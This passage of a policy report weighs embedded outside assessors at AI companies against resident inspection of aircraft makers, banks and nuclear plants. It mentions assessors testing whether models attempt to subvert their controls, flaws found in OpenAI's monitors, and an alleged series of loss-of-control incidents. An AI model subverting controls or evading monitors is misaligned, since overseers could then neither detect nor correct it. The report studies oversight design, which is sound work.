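2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

A single clear counterexample can refute any of the first three claims, but confirming them is much harder. Suppose Apollo reads 3,000 random transcripts from OpenAI's internal use and finds no attempt at subversion. The true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 (three divided by 3,000), which would mean 5,000 attempts over five million internal runs. The estimate also applies only to the runs Apollo sampled from, so a sample from one model and one month would reveal little about other models or months.

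Apollo can see the code, data, training runs and saved checkpoints relevant to its claims, but only for agreed models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information if it judges that sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

OpenAI may likewise request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not because a finding is bad for the company. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, and it will list the questions it could not assess. Apollo plans two reports, one on training and one on tests, internal use and detection.

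The rules on talking to employees are stricter. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may talk to about confidential matters, though Apollo can suggest names. If other employees approach Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

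There is a good reason for some of this, since an engineer may be wrong or know only part of the story, and quoting every remark in a report would discourage employees from speaking frankly. But an employee with a serious concern is unlikely to raise it if the employer has to join the conversation. A rule that let Apollo speak to anyone in private, but required it to confirm the facts before publishing, would guard against errors without deterring employees from raising concerns. METR had recommended private interviews in October.

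| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people, under a pledge of permanent access | Six people for four months |
| Systems and records | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can use | Material relevant to four claims, for agreed models and periods |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI judges infeasible or insecure to share, or a threat to its intellectual property |
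| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information, including evidence |
| If they disagree | METR can publicly question redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

### Employee-like access?

Few employees work under terms like Apollo's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointing out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Transluce said that its assessment was not comparable to employee-level access. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that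 METR's scope is narrower than the one METR had proposed.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's promise. His conclusion is fair, though as a first attempt the agreements go well beyond a week of querying a model before its release. They probably also satisfy the accord, which asks for much less than Altman did.

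Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that by early December Alex Meinke, head of research at the assessor Apollo Research, had publicly accused OpenAI of not giving the promised access and of treating part of one model's training as the scope of the whole assessment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said assessors have access to the company's largest training run so far, the transcripts, the monitors and staff, and that Apollo can ask for more. He was also disappointed by what looked like an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued.

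Neither side has named a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Nightingale predicts in a memo that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That could well happen even if Chen's description is accurate, because one training run, however large, can't show that training in general does not encourage subversion. The quarrel shows the value of Apollo's right to explain its limits. Under a conventional non-disclosure agreement, the public might have learnt of the problem only from a thin final report, if at all.

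OpenAI had also dismissed three employees who worked on safety, in a dispute over confidential information. The three later said they were worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI could have had a genuine complaint about secrecy while also narrowing its commitment, and the public evidence does not establish why it dismissed them.

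The dismissals matter to the assessors either way. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Assessors depend on such people to learn which records exist and how to interpret them. The remaining staff may now be more careful about what they share.

### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the assessor

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own assessors. OpenAI often also approves each member of the team, according to Mother Jones. A company has legitimate reasons to vet people who will see its secrets, but it can also use vetting to exclude its most persistent critics. If it dislikes an assessor's work, it can choose not to hire that assessor again.

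Payment varies more. METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. It is funded from other sources, and reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. By contrast, Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire declined.

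The consulting company Accenture is another kind of assessor. Its AI business, Faculty, will evaluate Anthropic's models and safeguards, and Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". A large consultancy can supply far more staff than a non-profit, but it also sells clients help with using AI, so it gains if they trust the products it evaluates.

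When a company pays its assessor, the assessor has a financial reason to soften its findings. In a hypothetical case, an assessor earns $2 million a year from a client that normally stays five years, so keeping the client is worth $10 million. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, it costs the assessor an expected $3 million, however good the evidence is. The assessor can avoid that loss without lying, by accepting a narrower scope or describing a doubtful result more gently.

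METR refuses payment from the companies but still depends on them for access. Wijk and colleagues knew that a severe report on the Hugging Face attack might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They acknowledged that this influenced their judgement calls about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Economists have tested what happens when a company no longer chooses and pays its auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the most polluting factories had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They randomly assigned 233 factories to a new system and left the other 240 under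 the existing one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. So at least 52% of factories were breaking the limit while their auditors reported that they complied. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which is hard to explain by faulty equipment.

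Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones cut the most. Presumably their owners expected the regulator to act on honest reports.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each part contributed. It also concerned smokestack readings, which an engineer can take again. An assessor judging whether a model "would" subvert its controls has no such measurement to repeat, and two careful assessors might honestly disagree. The regulator in Gujarat also had many auditors to choose from, whereas very few organisations could do METR's work, so assigning assessors at random would mean little today.

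Parts of the system would still transfer because they don't need a large pool of assessors. Companies could pay into a central fund in proportion to their spending on training, and an independent body could use it to pay assessors at fixed rates. A second team could re-examine a random sample of the transcripts, which would also catch mistakes made by the AI agents that now do much of the reading.

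California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, passed a law on independent auditors in September 2026. A law can settle questions the accord left open, such as what counts as independence. The Gujarat results suggest judging any such law by who picks the auditor and who pays. Licensing can keep out incompetent auditors, but the auditors in Gujarat's old system were able to measure smoke accurately and had been given a reason not to by their clients.

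### Quicker than officials, but without their powers

The strongest argument for private assessors is speed. METR's team entered OpenAI on the day they reached agreement, 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and published four weeks later. The European Commission's questions about the summer's incidents did not reach OpenAI and Anthropic until October, too late to help a company repairing its systems in August. The Commission had only recently gained its enforcement powers, and it was gathering evidence for possible legal proceedings, which takes more care.

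Private organisations can also hire more easily. METR raised about seven times as much in six months as Congress gives CAISI, the American testing institute, in a year. Companies may be more open with private organisations, as with Britain's AISI, because these bodies can't fine anyone. METR could not have done its work without the researchers who took time to answer its questions.

Six people are still very few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects a team of that size to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. Some things will go unreviewed, and outsiders won't know which. METR's use of AI agents shows how a small team can review more and why it can't fully rely on the result.

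The deeper objection is that a private assessor can examine only what the company agrees to show. METR's agreement for the Hugging Face investigation, for example, excluded the question of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI can contest that number in court, but the state could raise the question without the company's permission, and a court can order OpenAI to produce the records that would answer it.

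Private assessors also can't make a company fix the problems they find or delay a model's release until it does. OpenAI voluntarily fixed the flaws that METR and Redwood found in its monitors. Publishing their findings gives assessors some influence, unless the company redacts the important parts.

A public authority could set the questions, guarantee access and pay for the assessment, while private specialists carried it out. The European Commission can already do most of this under the AI Act, though the experts it appointed would probably come from the same few organisations that now negotiate with OpenAI and Anthropic for each document and interview.

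## Inspectors inside companies: aircraft, banks and nuclear plants

Outside assessors have worked inside AI companies for only a few months, while American bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have had desks for decades inside the companies they oversee. The aviation regulator went further and let manufacturers' employees do much of its work.

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every American airliner before it enters service. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything itself, so Congress lets it delegate checks to qualified people at the manufacturer. The agency has done this for more than 50 years, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), and other countries' aviation authorities do the same.

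Under the present system, which dates from 2005, the FAA authorises a company such as Boeing to set up a unit of its own employees, called authorized representatives. Boeing pays them, but they act for the FAA. They inspect parts, study test results and decide whether the design meets the FAA's standards. The FAA is supposed to review their work, concentrating on the riskiest items, and then issue a type certificate approving the design. In principle the manufacturer has to show that an aircraft complies and the FAA has to find that it does, but when the FAA delegates the finding, Boeing employees do both.

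The main argument for delegation is that the people who know a design best usually work for the company that made it. The safety record also offers some support, though it is limited evidence about the present system. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, and from 2010 to 2018 American airlines had one passenger death in total while operating more than 10 million flights a year. But many of the aircraft they flew had designs that the FAA approved long before 2005.

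### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some situations, and added software called MCAS to compensate. MCAS could push the nose down without pilot input, and it relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors measuring the angle of the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, until the aircraft dived into the sea. On 10 March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off. The crashes killed 346 people.

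In 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing (32%). By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). The FAA was supposed to have its own engineers review new or safety-critical designs, and the flight-control software MCAS was both. In 2019 a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate.

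The House committee found that the Boeing employees who represented the FAA had noticed some of the problems. In several cases they raised an important issue inside Boeing but did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of the representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure".

FAA managers also sometimes sided with Boeing, overruling the agency's technical experts on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for Boeing's 787. In a later survey, 56% of the FAA's certification staff thought outsiders had too much influence on the agency. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, called this regulatory capture. A panel appointed by the transport secretary was less critical in January 2020 and recommended keeping delegation. The two views are compatible, since the committee had investigated only Boeing's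 unit.

The FAA had received warnings. In 2015 the transport department's inspector general found that the agency had no adequate method for deciding how many staff it needed to oversee the representatives, and that its inspectors often reported minor matters such as paperwork errors. The same year, Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle 13 cases, after FAA investigations found that some of the agency's representatives at Boeing had argued for the company instead. Boeing made more than $80 billion in gross profit while most of the violations were taking place, and the settlement was about 0.015% of that. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, unions representing the agency's engineers objected to a plan to rely more on audits after certification. They predicted that airlines would receive unsafe aircraft before anyone found the faults.

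In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but under stricter rules. The FAA now has to approve the individual engineers in a manufacturer's unit. The company can't stop them from talking to the FAA, and managers who interfere with their work risk civil penalties. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical features, including any system like MCAS that can move the flight controls by itself. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating any decision that depends on those assumptions.

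These rules closely address the failures, but there is little evidence yet on how well they work. An expert panel created by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's managers could still retaliate against representatives through pay and furlough decisions. A month earlier, a plug filling an unused doorway had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because Boeing workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. The Act's certification rules could hardly have prevented this, since the fault was in assembly, not design. The FAA responded by putting more of its own inspectors in the factories and limiting how many aircraft Boeing could build.

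If a public authority relied on the findings of an AI company's safety staff, those staff would be in much the same position as Boeing's representatives. They would know the systems best, but their managers would still decide their pay.

### Examiners with desks in the bank

At the largest American banks, examiners from the Federal Reserve and other regulators work on the premises all year. Smaller banks get a visit every 12 or 18 months. Examiners read loan files, question managers and rate the bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure). The rating, called CAMELS, covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Regulators keep the ratings secret, but a poor one can raise what the bank pays for deposit insurance and stop it from merging or opening branches.

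In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more to prevent the financial crisis. Beim reported that a number of people there thought supervisors had deferred too much to banks, and as a result had looked for problems less aggressively and had not followed up forcefully on those they found. "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in," one supervisor said. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), senior officers asked Beim, without giving a reason, to remove the remark, and he refused.

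Beim's evidence is opinion, so it can't show how many problems deference concealed, but the opinions came from people who had seen supervision from inside. Congress gave the Federal Reserve much more power over banks in 2010. Four years later, former employees were still making troubling complaints about the New York Fed's examination teams, according to *Senate Hearing 113-570*.

If examiners are this deferential, a bank might behave the same without them. Economists have tested this by studying cases where supervision changed for reasons unrelated to the banks' condition.

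### A district that lost its supervisors

Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, studied savings and loan associations, which took deposits and mostly lent money for homes. In September 1983 the office that supervised them in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Thirty-seven of the 48 employees in its supervision division resigned rather than move. Only two field supervisors remained for almost 500 associations, and supervision took about two years to return to normal.

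The rules stayed the same, so Kandrac and Schlusche could separate the effect of supervision from the effect of regulation. They compared federally chartered associations in the district with those elsewhere, before and after the move, measuring the share of assets in risky property investments that Congress had recently allowed, such as construction loans.

That share rose by about 3.5 percentage points more in the district than elsewhere on average, and by over 7 points more by the end of 1985. The typical association's own capital was only about 3.5% of its assets, so losing half of an extra 7 points would have used up all of that capital. The district's associations also grew 15–21% faster. Their reported capital ratios improved slightly, but only through accounting devices, without which their capital fell by about one percentage point of assets. A regulator that relied on the associations'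 own figures would have thought they were getting safer.

The oil boom and bust in Texas could have explained the results, so Kandrac and Schlusche compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, neither of which depended much on oil, and found the same pattern. Commercial banks in the district had a different supervisor and showed no such change. The risky lending also stopped growing in early 1986, when other districts sent 250 supervisors and examiners for an intensive six-week inspection.

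Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the gap in supervision caused about 24 additional failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion. They call this calculation naive because it combines several estimates. The direction of the effect is much more certain than the total. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), the published version, reaches the same conclusions. The supervisors visited the associations but did not live in them, so the results show the value of regular inspection rather than of permanent residence.

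### One bank, two regulators

Banks can often choose their regulator by choosing between a state and a national charter, so a lenient regulator may have attracted weak banks, which makes regulators hard to compare. Since the mid-1990s, however, state and federal regulators have taken turns examining most state-chartered banks, on a fixed schedule that does not depend on the bank's condition. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses this rotation to compare the ratings that the two regulators gave the same bank under the same rules between 1996 and 2010.

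Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners 38%, whereas each would have made about half if they were equally strict. State examiners also made 55% of the upgrades, so they partly reversed the federal decisions. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, which leave the most room for judgement.

Banks' behaviour changed along with their ratings. While a federal regulator was in charge, banks held more capital and reported more bad loans and lower profits, but their lending grew just as fast. States with more lenient regulators had more bank failures. This comparison between states is weaker evidence than the rotation between regulators, because a depressed local economy could lead to both lenient supervision and bank failures.

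Agarwal and colleagues found that concern for the local economy was the most important reason state examiners were lenient, with local unemployment having the largest effect. A regulator can thus weigh prosperity against safety even if nobody has told it to promote the industry. State regulators were also more lenient where they had less money and fewer skilled staff. The study found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

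Even examiners from the same agency may judge a bank differently. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues found in *Noisy Experts?* that individual examiners use considerable personal discretion, so a bank's rating depends partly on who examines it.

Closer supervision does not seem to hurt banks' business much. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser compared banks that get extra attention because they are among the largest in their Federal Reserve district with similar banks elsewhere. The closely supervised banks' loans were less risky and the banks suffered less in downturns, but they grew as fast and were as profitable.

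### Inspectors at the reactor

*NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* (Lochbaum, 2014) traces resident inspection of nuclear plants to a trial that the Atomic Energy Commission began in June 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulating civilian nuclear plants in 1975, made the practice permanent in 1977. At least two inspectors now work full-time at every operating plant. Each morning an inspector learns the state of the reactor from the control room operators, attends the plant's planning meeting and reports to the NRC's regional office, according to an NRC presentation on the website of Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority.

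A federal rule, reproduced by FindLaw, gives the inspectors their right of entry. The operator must give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to identity, security and radiation checks. It must also provide office space, for which the rule suggests 250 square feet (about 23 square metres). Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. OpenAI promised its outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026, but unlike a nuclear operator, it can decide what that access covers.

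The inspectors usually live near the plant, so the NRC tries to keep them from becoming too close to the plant's staff. They must disclose existing relationships with employees, and they can stay at one plant for at most seven years. The agency also discourages them from joining employees' social activities (NRC, 2022). It publishes their inspection reports, the safety indicators that each plant submits every three months, and its detailed inspection procedures. The American framework for reviewing AI models, by contrast, remains secret.

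The NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* credits the inspectors with contributing directly to plant safety, but the agency is judging its own programme. The best-known failure was at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in March 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. Resident inspectors had been at the plant for years without finding the damage. The NRC had considered making the plant shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001 but let it run until February 2002. Its inspector general concluded that the NRC had done so largely to spare the owner the cost.

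### Promoting an industry and policing it

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage civilian nuclear power and to regulate its safety. By the early 1970s critics, including some of the commission's own experts, were accusing it of playing down doubts about the emergency cooling systems meant to prevent a meltdown. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission. It gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and development to another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy.

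Attitudes changed slowly after the split. After a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, President Carter's commission of inquiry found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC. Many of the NRC's staff had come from its predecessor. The Davis-Besse decision suggests that concern for operators' costs lasted much longer.

The FAA also had a duty to promote aviation. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and critics blamed the FAA for being too easy on the fast-growing airline. Later that year, two decades before the FAA approved the 737 MAX, Congress removed the duty to promote aviation and made safety the agency's highest priority. The law still requires the FAA to encourage the development of civil aviation.

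Neither reform is strong evidence that changing a regulator's mission is enough. Officials can still favour an industry because they depend on it for information or, like the state bank examiners, because they worry about jobs. But an agency's mission does affect whom it hires and what its managers can defend in public, so removing a dual mandate is probably worthwhile. The American testing institute did the opposite in 2025, when it took on the job of promoting American AI.

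### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The industries have dealt with the risks of long-term access in different ways:

| | Aircraft certification | Large banks | Nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Boeing's representatives are its permanent staff | Usually about five years for lead examiners | At most seven years at one plant |
| Funding | Boeing pays the representatives | Fees from banks, or the Federal Reserve's own income | Mostly fees that Congress requires operators to pay |
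| Right of entry | The FAA can inspect, but company staff do most checks | Legal right | Legal right, equal to an employee's |
| Published findings | The certificate, with little of the evidence | Ratings stay secret | Inspection reports and safety indicators |

The case for rotation depends on newcomers being able to do the job. In 1986 the visiting supervisors in Dallas had no personal knowledge of the associations they inspected, yet the growth in risky lending stopped when they arrived. That is encouraging, but no study here tests the NRC's seven-year limit. An agency that moves inspectors often can also lose knowledge and staff. A Government Accountability Office review of resident inspector rotation examined how moving several inspectors within a short time affected safety and recruitment. Rotation between agencies can also weaken supervision, which Agarwal and colleagues found became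 more lenient when a bank's two regulators began taking turns instead of both taking part every time.

A regulator's independence depends less on whether companies pay its fees than on whether they can take those fees elsewhere. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007, when its previous regulators were becoming stricter. Washington Mutual, which provided more than a tenth of that office's income, failed in 2008 after the office had delayed corrective action. It was the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress later abolished the office. Nuclear operators also pay their regulator, but they can't choose another one.

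No researcher has isolated the effect of a legal right of entry. There is indirect evidence from the savings associations, whose risks grew when examiners visited less often. The 737 MAX case suggests that the right should cover what staff know as well as the premises, because FAA inspectors could have entered Boeing's offices without knowing what to ask.

The evidence for publishing inspectors' findings is the thinnest. Agarwal and colleagues needed confidential data to discover that different regulators were treating banks differently, so outsiders could not have complained about it. The New York Fed kept Beim's report private until the official inquiry into the crisis released it in 2011. Banks have a special reason for secrecy, because a bad rating could make depositors rush to withdraw their money. An AI developer's main reason is that attackers could use an unrepaired flaw, and this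 no longer applies once the company has fixed it.

### Where AI differs

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses the FAA, the NRC and the American medicines regulator as models for approving frontier AI, but warns that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow. The FAA was already dividing up the work on the 737 MAX in 2013 and approved the aircraft in 2017, while OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra between April and the end of November 2026. Resident inspection would suit this pace better than FAA-style certification, because a certificate applies to a particular design, while an inspector's right to read incident reports and question engineers continues when the model changes.

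Inspecting AI companies is also difficult because the standards are unsettled. Boeing's representatives could compare a part with a written rule, but AI companies and officials have not yet agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify action. Judging an AI company is therefore more like rating a bank's management, on which state and federal examiners differed most. Even settled standards can be inadequate. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the 737 MAX had complied with the regulations, which led the House committee to conclude that the regulations themselves were deficient.

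One clear advantage of AI is that a company can let several authorities test the same model at once without anyone travelling. Two institutes could each rate it before seeing the other's rating, which would expose the kind of differences that alternating bank examinations took years to reveal. Inspectors would still need to be on site to learn what remote tests miss, but there need not be many of them. At the NRC's minimum of two per site, the six companies that signed the White House accord would need 12 inspectors, although METR already has six people at Anthropic alone.

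Rotating AI inspectors would be harder than rotating nuclear inspectors, who can move to another plant without taking much that would help its owner compete. An AI inspector would move from one rival to another, perhaps knowing how the first company trains its models. A public authority could create a cooling-off period by sending inspectors back to its own laboratory between postings. Their knowledge might be out of date in only a year or two.
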